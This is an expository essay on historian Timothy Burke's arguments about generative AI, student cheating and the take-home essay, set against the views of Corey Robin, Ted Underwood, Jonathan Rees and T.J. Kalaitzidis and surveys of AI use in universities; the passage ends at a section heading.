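# Timothy Burke on generative AI, student writing and assessment in college teaching

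## Burke, his newsletter and the college essay, 2022 to 2024

Timothy Burke, a professor of history at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, has written for many years about how American colleges work. He first did so on a blog, Easily Distracted, which East, in *Brutalizing academe*, counted among the best on the internet about academic life. Around 2021 he moved to the newsletter platform Substack, where he writes Eight by Seven, a daily mix of history, politics, cooking, academia and "geek culture". Reletter's directory entry *Eight by Seven* lists 995 issues. His posts on universities, usually labelled "Academia", include his arguments about generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Claude that produces text and other material on request.

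Burke criticized his profession well before that software arrived. In the post that East quotes, he defends young professors who feel detached from their institutions. He argues that universities keep replacing permanent jobs with badly paid temporary ones, so anyone who lands a permanent job knows that luck had a lot to do with it. He examines the institution before the people who disappoint it, and he later treats student cheating in much the same way.

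Burke teaches at Swarthmore, a small residential college with about 1,700 students, based on the student newspaper's figures. The college is devoted to liberal education, undergraduate study meant to develop broad understanding and judgement as well as prepare students for a job, and much of the teaching happens in discussion. In a post from 2025 or later, *Academia: The Questions Are Big! It's the Curricula That Got Small*, Burke concedes that what he recommends to other teachers is possible only in very small classes at colleges like his own.

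### What the take-home essay was for

A take-home essay is a graded paper that students write outside class, unsupervised. In "The College Essay Is Dead", an Atlantic article of 6 December 2022, Stephen Marche wrote that the undergraduate essay had been the centre of humanities teaching for generations. Members of a linguists' mailing list were soon discussing the passage in *Disagreement about AI and education* (2022). Hodges (2025), in The History Teacher, gives the standard reason for the assignment, which is that humanities students from middle school onwards should learn to make clear, specific arguments from evidence, and that the take-home essay is a common way to develop and assess that ability.

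Developing an ability and assessing it are different jobs. The first happens while the student is writing. The political theorist Corey Robin, whose own reaction to ChatGPT comes below, described it as learning to take a confusing situation, pick out what matters in it and put it in order. In his courses that meant several drafts, intensive comments and individual conversations, and he thought the habit carried over into being a good friend, parent or citizen. Assessment starts when the paper comes in. The teacher reads it for signs that the student has understood the books, and turns the verdict into a grade. (Burke would later add a less flattering purpose, that of making students do the reading at all.)

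A teacher grading a paper sees only the finished work. If the argument holds together and gets the book right, the teacher infers that the student read the book and worked the argument out, and grades accordingly. This inference was never certain, because a student could always get somebody else to write the paper, which the British call "commissioning". Jacobs (2024), in *Chatbots and the Problems of Life*, points out that before the internet this was expensive and therefore rare, because the student had to find a clever person and pay them. That expense kept the inference reasonably reliable.

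OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the cost of having an essay written fell to almost nothing. The program had more than 100 million active users within two months, according to *What Does ChatGPT Mean for the Future of Academic Writing?* (2023), in Swarthmore's student newspaper, The Phoenix. Professors began trying their own questions on it. Wesleyan University's *Ghost in the Machine* (2023) reports that Mary Alice Haddad, who teaches government there, entered a version of a key question from her midterm on Japanese politics, which asked for one difference between Japanese and American democracy in 500 words. ChatGPT produced a B-plus answer, and her first thought was that she would have to go back to handwritten exams in the classroom. A B-plus paper is good enough to go unnoticed among those students wrote themselves.

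ChatGPT did more damage to the essay as a measure of students' work than as practice in writing. Teachers no longer know which papers to trust, so the measure fails for the whole class, while the practice is lost only to students who have a machine do the work. Those who write their own essays still get whatever students used to get from writing. Chris Grobe made a similar distinction in early 2023 in *Why I'm Not Scared of ChatGPT*, in The Chronicle of Higher Education. He argued that the people announcing the death of the essay were worried less about writing as an aid to thought than about writing assessment, a tool for sorting students and handing out distinctions. How much professors had lost to ChatGPT depended a good deal on which of the two they cared about.

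### Swarthmore in the first months

Burke's first reaction to ChatGPT remains unclear. His earliest firmly dated post found on AI and teaching is from 2 January 2025. A teacher of script analysis quotes it at length in *The Simulcraprum* (2025). An undated post, *Academia: Is AI Hype? (Yes)*, touches on cheating, but it may date from these years or later.

The three colleagues of Burke's whom The Phoenix interviewed about ChatGPT in February 2023 were more curious than alarmed. Sam Handlin, a political scientist, was "blown away" by its Shakespearean sonnets and planned to use it in his teaching, although he found that its answers turned to bluster when he pressed for specifics. Kara Dimitruk, an economist, had been running her own essay prompts through it and considered bringing the results to class so that students who had done the reading could say what was wrong with them.

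Peter Schmidt, who teaches English literature, had already tried something like this with essays about Thomas Jefferson and slavery. One essay portrayed Jefferson as wholly against slavery. Another described his ideas as contradictory but did not explain the contradictions well. In a different class, ChatGPT's answers contained invented quotations and got whole plot lines wrong. Schmidt saw some teachers moving towards suspicion of every paper and others towards using the program in class, and the faculty planned a meeting to discuss this.

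An exercise like Dimitruk's or Schmidt's suits a college where a class can discuss one bad essay in detail. It also depended on the essay having flaws that students could see. For a few months those flaws seemed to offer some protection, because a teacher who knew the book would notice if ChatGPT got the plot wrong.

### Two responses from July 2023

Robin had taken comfort in a similar thought. His argument and the literary scholar Ted Underwood's reply a day later are now dated, since both men were writing about the ChatGPT of summer 2023, a much weaker program than the ones students use today. But Burke's later position is easier to understand when compared with theirs.

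In *How ChatGPT changed my plans for the fall* (2023), Robin recounts that he had assumed anyone able to get a good paper out of ChatGPT, and to get it past an alert teacher, must already know most of what he was trying to teach. He was also a little proud of setting unusual questions. Then an article by a Harvard undergraduate made him doubt his assumption, and he asked his 15-year-old daughter to run some of his take-home questions through the program. He had set them the previous year in two courses, one on politics and literature and one on American political thought.

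The first answers reassured him. They were fluent and well organised, without the usual gaps in logic, but they lacked a strong thesis and wasted space on exposition. They also brought in texts the class had not read and made elementary mistakes about the ones it had, including their genre. Robin could not easily have proved that a student hadn't written them, but he could have given them a C or lower under his ordinary marking rules, which would have been deterrent enough. Then his daughter kept adding conditions to her instructions, and the essays became more specific and pointed until they answered even the obscure questions very well.

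Robin had assumed that a student couldn't steer ChatGPT towards a good essay without real mastery of writing. He gave up that assumption because the student only needs to recognise a good essay, and he knew from long experience that students who struggle to write a thesis statement can spot one "a mile away" in somebody else's paper. This was one family's informal trial, with a judge who knew exactly what he was reading, and Underwood allowed that not every 15-year-old would have managed it. Still, because Robin had thought it impossible, one teenager's success was enough to refute his old position.

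So for the first time in nearly thirty years of teaching, Burke decided to set in-class midterms and finals, "until a better option comes along". He took no pleasure in this, because the comments and redrafting had been the part of teaching he valued. He doubted that any other medium could do what writing does, and the closest he knew of was psychoanalysis five days a week.

Jason Mittell, a professor who had taught for 23 years, asked in the comments why Robin should give up essays if they served his goals better. He suggested telling students that AI is off limits and letting them decide whether to learn or to cheat. He argued that exams would punish honest students, who learn most from writing and from a teacher's comments on it, and he did not think it was his job to police or rank students. Several people disagreed. One held that accurate assessment is a teacher's first duty and that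 cheats' good grades are unfair to everyone else. Another thought honest students would be discouraged by seeing machine-written papers do well. A third, E.E. Wilson, said that grading and commenting on large amounts of text that no student had written was too depressing to bear.

Wilson's reply seems the hardest for Mittell to answer. Mittell doesn't much care about grades, so the complaint about fairness has little force against him. But he does care about feedback, and a teacher can no longer give it with any confidence when AI may have written half the drafts. Exams, though, have drawbacks that Robin's post leaves out. One commenter warned that supervised writing favours students from privileged backgrounds who already know how to produce what the professor expects. Another, Rachel Thorsett, proposed a compromise in which students get the question the day before, think about it and even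 discuss it with AI, and then write the essay in class without notes, which would show if the AI had helped them think.

Underwood, who teaches at the University of Illinois, thought in-class exams were a good short-term answer. In *We can save what matters about writing at a price*, Underwood (2023) looked for a longer-term answer for work that takes more thinking than fits into an exam period. The common advice at the time was to teach the process of writing, and a task force of the two main American associations for teachers of language and composition had just recommended it. Students would document how an idea developed from a first insight through second thoughts to a final draft, and reflect on their own thinking as they went. Underwood liked the recommendation but did not expect it to be enough by itself, because software would eventually fake the process convincingly too. If professors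 have a fixed stock of wisdom to pass on, he wrote, the game is over once a model has learned it.

Burke thought professors should ask questions that nobody has answered yet. He took the scientific experiment as his model, because faked results won't replicate, and if a simulated result holds in the real world, scientists treat it as a discovery. Advanced students could therefore interview people, do ethnography, search archives or assemble collections of texts for analysis. In a comment under his own post, he distinguished assignments that have students rehearse existing knowledge from harder ones that require them to get beyond it, and said professors had long pretended that most take-home essays were the harder kind. He still saw value in rehearsal, but thought it would have to move to pencil and paper, which meant more in-person exams. He argued that "patching pedagogy" would not be enough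 and that the disciplines' own ways of thinking would have to change.

The comparison with experiments is flawed because replication can show that a result is sound without showing that the student who handed it in learned anything. A student could in principle get a sound new result from software while understanding very little of it. Fieldwork and archival research are less exposed to this problem than most assignments, mainly because somebody has to go and do them. Underwood admitted that he could not yet say how to preserve interpretation, theory, critique or debate about values, which were a large part of what humanities essays were about.

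Others have since denied that anything so drastic is needed. An essay published by the American Association of University Professors argues that "with just a few adjustments" professors can keep largely the same teaching methods and goals, and that administrators and faculty who think otherwise have fallen for Silicon Valley's rhetoric. Hendrick's *The Death of the University Degree* reports that the University of Glasgow has announced a return to in-person examinations, Robin's reluctant stopgap.

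## January 2025: why cheating was not his main worry

Burke's post of 2 January 2025 was about what generative AI would do to teaching and public life. His argument about cheating is taken here from the passages quoted in *The Simulcraprum* and the script-analysis teacher's paraphrase. According to these sources, students cheating with AI was not Burke's main worry. He thought cheating was an old problem and not entirely the students' fault.

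### Essays as proof of reading

Burke started from the reasons teachers assign papers. One common reason is to make students do the reading and show that they did it, which he wrote had always been "a baleful mistake". Presumably this is because somebody with a plot summary and decent lecture notes can write a passable paper about a novel, and somebody who read every page can write a bad one. If a paper is only meant to prove that students did the reading, a student who can look well read some other way has little reason to write it.

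He thought it just as mistaken to believe that "a large quantity of writing would by itself secure mastery". The words "by itself" leave room for courses like Corey Robin's, which are built on comments and redrafting. But a student who writes ten papers a term and gets each one back with a grade and two lines of comment is mostly practising how to produce papers.

Burke then added the large introductory course, in which hundreds of students listen to lectures and meet in groups with teaching assistants. He wrote that this combination "has always encouraged cheating", along with kinds of dishonesty that no one can detect. A teaching assistant who has barely spoken to a student has nothing to compare the paper with, unlike a professor who has listened to that student in a seminar for two months.

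Burke's claim that these courses always invited cheating is plausible as an account of temptation and opportunity. It doesn't establish how much cheating there used to be, and undetectable cheating leaves no record to count. It also leaves out the fall in the price of a ghostwritten paper. Burke could be right about the courses and still underrate the effect of making cheating free.

### What writing should do instead

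Burke put the point more harshly in his later post on big questions and small curricula, where he said most faculty had used writing as "a wheel of pain that forced students to read the books". (The image presumably comes from the film *Conan the Barbarian*, in which the enslaved hero pushes a huge mill round for years.) He had felt this since he sat on a committee that "saddled" his college with required writing-focused courses. He added that John Warner's 2018 book *Why They Can't Write* "put an exclamation point" on the feeling.

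Warner has taught college writing for twenty years at five institutions, according to *More Than Words*, a Tea for Teaching podcast episode about his later book on writing and AI. In *Generative AI Is Not Our Peer* (2025), he explained that he is a sceptic of AI rather than a "refuser", and that he first looks at what is important about the human activity a language model might replace. When a paper is set only to enforce reading, the important part is the reading, and a student can now hand in the paper without doing the reading.

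Burke says writing is better used to stimulate thinking and to communicate. The script-analysis teacher had planned a course around similar aims. Students would write to understand a play, then revise their writing so that somebody else could understand it. The teacher planned to split one section of about 40 students in two, which might qualify the course as "writing-intensive" and bring extra help. Instead, the teacher ended up with 52 students across the two classes and, for the first time in over a decade of teaching the course, no assistants. The teacher found Burke's criticism painful but accurate, and couldn't see how one person could do what it called for.

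Burke also doubts that the old papers taught very much. He asks colleagues whether they are confident that what their students wrote twenty years ago helped those students learn the subject or gave them skills they built on later. Robin was confident that his students' essays did. Both men are relying on their impressions as teachers, and they may have different papers in mind, since Robin's essays were hardly drudgery.

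The wheel did get some students to open the book they had to write about, though. The script-analysis teacher tries not to use papers for this and instead sets short daily quizzes to police reading and attendance, a practice the teacher is "uneasily resigned to". Teachers who give up the essay as proof of reading still have to get students to read, and in a big lecture course they will probably replace it with another wheel.

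### Rules, learning and blame

Elsie McDowell, a student quoted in Public Seminar's *What If Using AI Isn’t Cheating* (2025), warned that students are cheating en masse with AI tools, "all the while making ourselves stupider". She describes both rule-breaking and harm to learning, and her word "ourselves" also raises the question of who is responsible. These issues need separate answers, and Burke gives a clear one only on responsibility.

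Practically every university honour code forbids unauthorized help with an assignment, as *Collections* (2023), a blog post about ChatGPT, pointed out in the program's first months. The argument that AI use breaks this rule is that a chatbot that writes any part of a paper is unauthorized help. Burke doesn't argue the point, and writes of cheating and dishonesty as if everyone knew what counted. But what counts depends on what a teacher or college has authorized, which is often unclear. Public Seminar quotes a report that some students were labelled cheats for legitimate uses of AI, or just for using a grammar checker. Faculty then asked students to avoid AI or at least disclose it, which wasn't enough. A reader commented under Daily Nous' *Grammarly Is a Cheating Machine* (2026) that some schools pay for ChatGPT or similar services for their students. A student at such a school might fairly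 ask which uses are unauthorized.

Whether AI harms learning is a question for experiments, and Burke offers none. Hendrick describes a randomized trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with ChatGPT got 57.5% of the answers right, against 68.5% for those who had studied traditionally, and the gap remained after adjusting for time spent. Hendrick adds that Rismanchian has since found the same pattern outside the laboratory, among millions of students over several years. Barcaui's trial tested memory, not essay writing. Still, the ChatGPT group used it as part of the experiment, so it seems that AI can impair learning even when nobody cheats.

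If an essay was only ever a wheel of pain, a student who has AI write it misses out on the reading and not much else, but if it was an exercise in thinking, the student misses out on that too. Burke's attack on the old essay therefore doesn't make AI-written papers harmless, and nothing he wrote commits him to that view.

Burke is much more definite about blame. He argues that if a class has 750 students who can all pass their work to ChatGPT, the problem is the class itself and its place in the curriculum, "but it's easier to blame the students and the AI". He calls generative AI "to some extent a punishment" for professors who put off working out why they assigned writing. He also partly agrees with T.J. Kalaitzidis of Brown University that many of these professors have responded to AI with more policing.

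Burke says cheating is "not entirely" the students' fault, which leaves them some of the blame, but he doesn't say how much. Hendrick reports that Kizilcec, Chirikov and Smirnov surveyed over 95,000 students at twenty American research universities, and that 9% admitted using generative AI to cheat. Among daily users of AI, more than one in four did. If 9% is roughly right, most students did not use AI to cheat even though their universities have many large lectures, so course design can't be the whole explanation.

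The true figure is probably higher, because people underreport their own cheating. A working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research also suggests this (Whitford, *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, 2026). Only a minority of American college students said they used AI to write essays, solve problem sets or summarize assigned readings, but most said they knew others who did. That doesn't establish the rate either, since many students may know the same heavy user. A better test of Burke's claim would compare large lecture courses with small discussion classes like his. A survey confined to research universities also leaves out colleges like Swarthmore.

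### The student who only used Grammarly

The script-analysis teacher agreed with Burke that some students had always bluffed their way through essays, but still thought that AI "really has changed the game". A student who pastes in text from a website knows on some level that this is wrong. The teacher feared that, more and more often, students were instead writing a draft and running it through Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker, as the teacher used to recommend. The program swaps words and phrases for "better" ones until the essay resembles the ship of Theseus, which in the old puzzle has every plank replaced.

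Some students do use this as an excuse, and advice circulates online to "just say you used Grammarly". But the teacher believed others were honestly confused to learn they had violated the course policy, because as far as they knew, they had written something and proofread it.

The teacher also thought that the edited version was usually worse. It had more adverbs and long words, gushing praise for the playwright and grand talk about universal themes. A colleague who used to get "terribly written papers with some good ideas" now got perfectly written ones with terrible ideas. The teacher argued that students who are only beginning to learn what criticism is can't see what has gone wrong, and that the software makes it less likely that they ever will. Three months later, in *AI Blues* (2025), the teacher complained that most students don't recognize that a writer has a voice. The course dealt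 only with the structure of plays, so the teacher could detect AI use from vague paragraphs about theme and character, though usually not until halfway through a paper.

This is the impression of one tired grader, who couldn't know which students were honestly confused or how many AI-edited papers had gone unnoticed. It also seems to conflict with Robin's experience that weak writers can spot a good thesis statement in somebody else's paper. Both could be right, since it is probably easier to recognize a clear claim in a stranger's essay than to notice what a program has done to your own sentences. The complaint about quality is out of date, because the programs of late 2026 write much better than those the teacher was reading. Many good readers may now miss the difference too.

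The worry about innocent use has become more complicated. Grammarly has spent several years rebranding itself as an AI platform, as Barker explained in *Grammarly Revisited* (Carleton College, 2025), and it was drawing more web traffic than Claude or Copilot. Patrick Lin dated the change to early 2023 in a comment under the Daily Nous post. According to the University at Buffalo's faculty guide, *Grammarly's New AI Tools*, subscribers can now generate a whole essay, disguise its origin with a "humanizer" and insert citations to articles they haven't read. Students who use a humanizer do so deliberately, but the same program corrects commas and writes essays, and often a student only has to click "Accept", so a student can drift from one to the other without ever deciding to cheat.

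Burke's argument deals well with the question of blame here, because if students aren't wholly at fault when they cheat knowingly, they are less at fault when they follow a teacher's advice to proofread. He had already considered this kind of confusion in *Evidence Is Old-Fashioned?*, a response to a New York Times article about the claim that students don't know that copying another writer word for word is plagiarism. The piece is undated, but it opens with the latest fuss over the conservative publisher Andrew Breitbart, who died in 2012, so it is probably more than a decade older than ChatGPT. Burke was sympathetic to "certain versions" of the claim. He agreed that colleges often do a poor job of teaching students to cite online material, and that people writing together on networks had developed new ways of making texts.

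His claim that the problem is old fits the Grammarly case less well. The old problem was dishonesty that no one could detect, and this case may involve no dishonesty. A better reason for assigning the essay would not prevent it either, because the student may have read the play, thought about it and written an honest draft, then lost the draft's voice at the last step while trying to communicate. Burke's preference for live discussion would help in a small class, where the teacher could ask what a strange sentence meant, but it would help much less with 52 students and no assistants.

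Burke's objection in the January post to companies putting generative AI into "every tool we use" fits the Grammarly case better than anything he wrote there about cheating. He thought the practice would leave people with "a new mediating layer" that no one, expert or otherwise, could understand or control. He was writing about society as a whole, but a proofreading program that quietly rewrites an essay is a fair small example.

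### The fear for public knowledge

This was what worried Burke most in January 2025, possibly more than the "dark political clouds" of that winter. At best, he wrote in the passages quoted in *The Simulcraprum*, people would live with a constant hum of interference and complain about one black box to another. At worst, they could trust nothing beyond their immediate surroundings. AI companies were training models on text that other models had produced, and he expected the errors to spread through every mass medium until, as on a toxic waste site, nobody could clean them out. By late 2026, AI-written text was widespread. In a note from May, Willison (2026) recommends an article by Jason Koebler on how AI writing online has become impossible to avoid and exhausting to filter, and even distorts how people write. That supports Burke's prediction that the material would spread, but not his claim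 that the damage is permanent, and the models have improved a great deal since he wrote. Burke also predicted in the same post that compulsory brown-outs in ordinary homes, to free up power for AI, were "probably only a few years away". Less than two years have passed, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

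## What he says AI exposed about college teaching

In a January 2025 post, Burke mostly feared what generative AI would do to the world outside the classroom. In his post on big questions and small curricula, he turned to colleges themselves. That post is undated, but he almost certainly wrote it after the January post, because he cites the eighth version of a 2025 paper and mentions the federal government's attack on higher education.

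Burke argues that even a professor who is certain AI has nothing to offer education must urgently deal with the weaknesses it has exposed. He admits the timing is bad, since the government is attacking universities, and compares the job to boarding up a house in a zombie apocalypse while somebody goes down to the basement to check on a bumping noise. But he thinks a response that merely defends higher education as it stood around 2015 is inadequate.

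An assignment can still be worthwhile even if a machine can do it, just as children learn something from doing arithmetic that a calculator does instantly. So Burke needs other reasons to think the old teaching was weak, and he finds many of them in a paper by T.J. Kalaitzidis.

### The paper Burke was answering

Kalaitzidis is a lecturer in education at Brown University. At its teaching centre, he also helps faculty rethink assignments and assessment in response to AI, according to Brown University's *Theodore J Kalaitzidis*. He posted his white paper, "How Generative AI Fixes What Higher Education Broke", on SocArXiv, a site where social scientists share papers before journals review them.

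In Burke's account of the paper, the American university of the Cold War became incoherent. It kept promising exploration and creativity while its courses fell back on memorizing and performing for a grade. Students have to commit to a discipline quickly and show outward signs of commitment before they understand it well enough to judge it. Departments want signs they can measure, so that tests and grades can prove that students have learned the discipline step by step. Successful students "understand the game and play it well", Kalaitzidis writes, and they either soon forget what they learned or remember it only in connection with the course.

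Burke thinks generative AI excels at "the rituals mistaken for learning", such as reciting facts out of context and complying on the surface. He thinks so many faculty see it as a deadly threat because it's hard to keep believing these rituals were learning when a program can perform them all. Many professors then "double down" on catching cheats, and he calls the result an "academic police state".

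Kalaitzidis's remedy is teaching that is high in both function and formalism, such as research practicums and simulations, with AI as a "thought partner". Judging by his examples, formalism is roughly how much structure the teaching has, and function is how much real work students do with what they learn. He rates laboratory classes low on function because they follow a script.

Burke accepts most of the diagnosis. He agrees that most colleges are nothing like the one faculty like to imagine, where a student starts with a big question, finds the discipline that handles it best and then commits to it. He speaks from long experience and offers no data. One commenter on the post thought the trouble starts earlier, with Advanced Placement, the high-school courses whose exams can earn college credit. The commenter wrote that many students take them to avoid studying a subject in college, and that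 the essay graders care above all about compliance with the rubric.

Burke adds his own example from computer science. A department that can't say what students learn from coding, apart from how to make computers do things, now has "a pretty serious teaching problem". He found the same fault in the essay as a "wheel of pain", and it may be easier to see in coding because AI programs now make computers do things very well. A department that values coding as training in breaking a problem into parts still has a reason to make beginners code by hand.

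### "Critical thinking"

Burke thinks Kalaitzidis is at his best on a sore point, the way professors and administrators exalt "critical thinking". He complains that the phrase is very hard to turn into anything concrete, in teaching or in professors' own work, and that it is often a kind of self-flattery. Professors like to believe that they constantly question their own authority and take nothing at face value, but most of those he has known don't. He doesn't really blame them, since anyone who did would be exhausted and barely able to finish a sentence without qualifying it away. So the term ends up either too vague to mean much or too narrow to cover what professors claim for it, and he calls it "a very bad hill to die on".

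Burke gives an example from a workshop, where another scholar assumed that the young people who discover universal lessons in the great books would all be men. Burke suggested that a woman might read the books differently. He is "pretty sure" the other man did not see this as useful critical thinking.

Burke makes a similar point with Bloom's taxonomy, a pyramid of kinds of learning with recall at the bottom and original work at the top. He says colleges talk as if students were at the top from the day they arrive, but most get there near the end of four years at best.

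*Three Pathways of Student-AI Interaction* (2026) supports Burke on the history. It traces the gap between the ideal of critical thinking and actual teaching back to work from 1985, finds it in several countries and holds that AI has only made the consequences acute and visible. But its author still wants students to think critically, and asks which ways of using a chatbot help. The ways considered include passively reviewing its output, asking it direct questions and carrying on a "strategic dialogue". A reader can therefore accept everything Burke says about the gap and still keep critical thinking as a goal.

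Another of Burke's readers defended the narrow version. The reader argued that original critical thinking is exceptionally hard, and that students invited to overturn a field's orthodoxy will mostly reinvent something like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning released. On this view, academia has been "probably correctly" rewarding people who master the orthodox tools. Corey Robin's aim for his essays, finding order in a confusing situation, is also narrow, and a teacher can teach it. Burke's criticism works better against the slogan than against courses like Robin's. But the same reader expected AI to soon use the orthodox tools better than people can, and then even the narrow version would need a new justification.

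### Policing

Burke thinks the "police state" passage fairly describes the mindset of many faculty at large research universities, who already know they can't keep AI out of big introductory courses. These courses are partly meant to weed students out, and Burke says his class of 750 can no longer do that. According to a figure cited by Northern Illinois University, 78% of faculty say cheating has increased.

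That is true only of unsupervised work, as an economics course at Kalaitzidis's university showed. Students averaged 96% on Professor Serrano's take-home midterm, in a course where the average had historically been between 65 and 80, according to Empowerly's *The real danger of AI in education isn't cheating*. Several students had answered one question in the same needlessly elaborate way, and ChatGPT gave the same answer when a teaching assistant entered the question. Serrano told the class he would count the midterm if scores on an in-person final were similar, but students averaged 48.6% on the final. API Evangelist (2026) adds that 18 students dropped the course, nine skipped the final and 19 failed.

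So a supervised exam can still weed students out harshly. The older averages are also awkward for Kalaitzidis, because they suggest that students used to learn something in this course that an exam could measure. He would presumably answer that the exam measured the wrong thing.

Brown's response fits Burke's view of policing better. Serrano reported his suspicions to Brown's academic code committee and, by API Evangelist's account, heard back only after he went public. His department chair then asked him to file a separate complaint with evidence for each student, 86 in all, which he called "ridiculous". According to Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026), a Brown spokesman replied that the procedure is the same for one student or several and that Serrano had not supplied the necessary details. A procedure that handles students one at a time is close to useless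 when a large part of a class may have cheated.

Supervised exams avoid this because someone watches all the students and nobody has to accuse anybody. In *Will AI Break the University?*, Truex counts 49 take-home exams at his university in one semester, down from 168 a year earlier. Many students told him they appreciated the change because it kept things fair, but he considers it a stopgap.

Burke objects to watching students on wider grounds in "Academia: Surveillance and In Loco Parentis" (probably December 2025, since Reletter lists it just before a post called "Happy Holidays!"), which isn't about AI or cheating. He argues that since the early 2010s colleges have built up cameras, controls on communication and rules for student groups, largely to protect themselves from liability. Students whose parents had watched them constantly found this normal, and some demanded more of it. He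 now wants colleges to "immediately know less about our students" and to trust them.

A professor who took this advice would probably not demand a record of every keystroke behind an essay, though Burke doesn't draw that conclusion. He also doesn't discuss a drawback of trust, which is that the teacher still doesn't know which drafts deserve comments, the same difficulty Jason Mittell has.

### Why he doubts the cure

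Burke isn't convinced that AI is the fix Kalaitzidis promises in the title. Kalaitzidis complains that critics of AI rely on conventional evidence of harm to learning, and so defend a model that was already indefensible. Burke replies that AI's promoters rely on the same kind of evidence, and that many of them have no wish to redesign education and are selling "a way of making its dysfunctions cheaper and more efficient".

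This is a fair reply, but conventional evidence still matters. In the trial that Hendrick describes, studying with ChatGPT weakened recall. Kalaitzidis places little value on recall, but Burke has more reason to care about the result because he believes students need to know a fair amount before they can explore a subject on their own.

He is also suspicious of AI literacy, which means understanding AI tools well enough to decide whether and how to use them. Kalaitzidis's practical proposals are mainly for this kind of literacy. Burke sees it as a conventional move in educational technology. When people argue fiercely about whether schools need some new device, somebody suggests that everyone should at least become literate in it, since nobody can choose freely in ignorance. He objects that "scoundrels can make" this move "as well as saints", and jokes that Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's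 *Crime and Punishment*, more or less acquires literacy in murder to decide whether to commit any more.

The joke is a little unfair, because a student can learn a lot about chatbots without handing any work to one. It fits Purdue University better. According to AI and Academia's *Higher education and AI in late 2025*, all Purdue students will need "AI working competency" to graduate. That leaves them little choice about learning to use AI.

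His other reason is that curricula are slow to change. The more formally a college teaches AI literacy, the harder the subject will be to remove once "AI" no longer means language models. He says some people who teach "media literacy" are still in effect describing the internet of the 1990s. The Swarthmore exercises of early 2023 became outdated much faster. Students who learned then to recognize ChatGPT by its blunders would be badly prepared for the programs of late 2026.

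Students do want help, however. A Brown University committee found that more than half of nearly 3,000 syllabi stated no AI policy, and the students who responded to the committee asked for clear rules and training in AI literacy. Burke agrees that more people need to understand generative AI so that they don't mistake it for something else. His objection applies most strongly to graduation requirements and permanent courses, and much less to a workshop rewritten every term. He might eventually agree that AI is useful, and he'd be tempted to use its marketability to persuade colleges to adopt the exploratory first year he wants.

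### The case for a few adjustments

Jonathan Rees, a historian at Colorado State University–Pueblo, thinks professors need to change far less. In *The AI Nuisance*, published by the AAUP in spring 2026, he disputes the premise of *How AI Is Changing Higher Education*, a 2025 Chronicle of Higher Education forum with 15 scholars and administrators. The editors had called ChatGPT's release "a clear inflection point". Rees calls it a nuisance, something beyond his control that he has to consider when he writes a syllabus. In 1994 The Chronicle announced a revolution in distance learning, and in 2012 it asked whether massive open online courses could save higher education. When smartphones arrived, Rees changed how he lectured, added more interaction and carried on.

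Rees's adjustments for AI are similarly modest. He requires particular terms from his lectures in midterm essays, has students underline their thesis, and limits the primary sources for a research paper to one database or website. He sees the work develop in steps, as he always has. He also grades more strictly, so work that once earned a C now gets an F. Although he bans AI, he is wary of failing anyone for using it, because he can't be certain they did unless they confess. He ignores detection software and grades the work as submitted. He won't go back to pencil and paper, because in history that would mean too much rote memorization and worse prose.

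Several of these measures work only if AI writes badly. Rees says that computer-written essays have no thesis to underline, and that the writing is unlikely to improve unless somebody designs an entirely new technology. He was wrong, since Robin's daughter had already got good essays out of ChatGPT in 2023, and the programs have improved enormously since then. A student can paste in the lecture notes along with the question. If the resulting essay is good, an instructor who grades it on its merits will give an A to work the AI wrote.

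Watching the work develop should hold up better, although Ted Underwood expected software to fake that too. In Times Higher Education's *Have chatbots killed the student essay?*, a University of Surrey lecturer describes a year of working closely with students on their skills after about 40 of some 900 pieces of work were pulled for misconduct, but in some areas most of the essays that summer had still "clearly" used AI. That is one marker's judgement, and teaching skills isn't the same as inspecting drafts, but the result should worry anyone relying on close attention alone. By contrast, Rees quotes Carlo Rotella, an English professor at Boston College, who was pleasantly surprised in November 2025 that the expected apocalypse had not come "just yet".

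Although they reach different conclusions, Rees and Burke both distrust the AI industry's promises, don't want teachers to spend their time trying to catch cheating, and expect some institutions to use AI to make a poor education cheaper. They disagree about the teaching that came before AI. Rees thinks his methods and goals were sound and wants to protect them, while Burke thinks much of what colleges did was already failing. They differ partly because Rees is writing mainly about his own syllabus and Burke about whole curricula, and a course can be good even when the curriculum is bad. They also use "critical thinking" differently. Rees quotes a sociologist's list of academic fads that includes it, then accuses AI's promoters of encouraging students to outsource it.

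A second AAUP essay, *AI and critical thinking*, contradicts Rees on the technology. It acknowledges that students have always cheated but argues that nothing has disrupted education "as quickly or as profoundly" as generative AI. It also blames rising costs, which push students to finish their degrees as fast as they can. Cleverer assignments or a better curriculum would do little to relieve that pressure.

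Evidence could settle part of the disagreement. To test Rees's adjustments, a college could compare the essays students write at home in courses like his with what the same students write under supervision. Serrano's class provided a similar comparison more or less by accident, and scores fell by 47 points, but those were economics exams, so we can infer little from them about history papers. Burke's claim is about the years before ChatGPT, so testing it would require old papers. Readers could compare first-year and final-year essays by the same students without knowing which was which. Ideally, they would also read work by students whose courses had assigned very little writing, since people also mature in four years. If the students who wrote a great deal improved no more than the others, then what Rees is trying to protect was never worth much.

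## How he would redesign teaching, and where that could work

In his post on big questions and small curricula, Burke summarizes the changes he has advocated. He says teachers should change the kind of writing they assign and concentrate on what students learn in live discussion. Classes should be more exploratory and more Socratic, with the teacher mostly asking questions. Teachers should also design syllabi to give students a broad understanding of a topic or theme, with less emphasis on mastery of a discipline.

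Burke doesn't give a sample assignment. Since he attacked the old essay as a "wheel of pain", he presumably wants students to write when they have something to work out or somebody to tell. Another historian describes a change of this sort in The Panorama's *Crushed by AI, Reborn Teaching with New Purpose* (2025). After ChatGPT answered the old essay questions well, the historian threw them all out and started again with the aim of making students think, particularly about how the past can seem both familiar and strange. That gives students a better reason to write, but they can paste the new questions into a chatbot just as easily.

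Burke doesn't say how he would grade students in this post either. Discussion makes grading harder because a professor can't reread a conversation. One possibility is an oral exam. In the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *In Praise of the Oral Exam*, an instructor describes a final requirement of a 25- to 30-minute conversation with each student. The instructor tells students it's a chance to appreciate how much they have grown over the term, but not that it's also meant to make them think and speak without ChatGPT. This would suit Burke's kind of class better than a written exam, since students would have practised talking about ideas all term.

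### A first year of open questions

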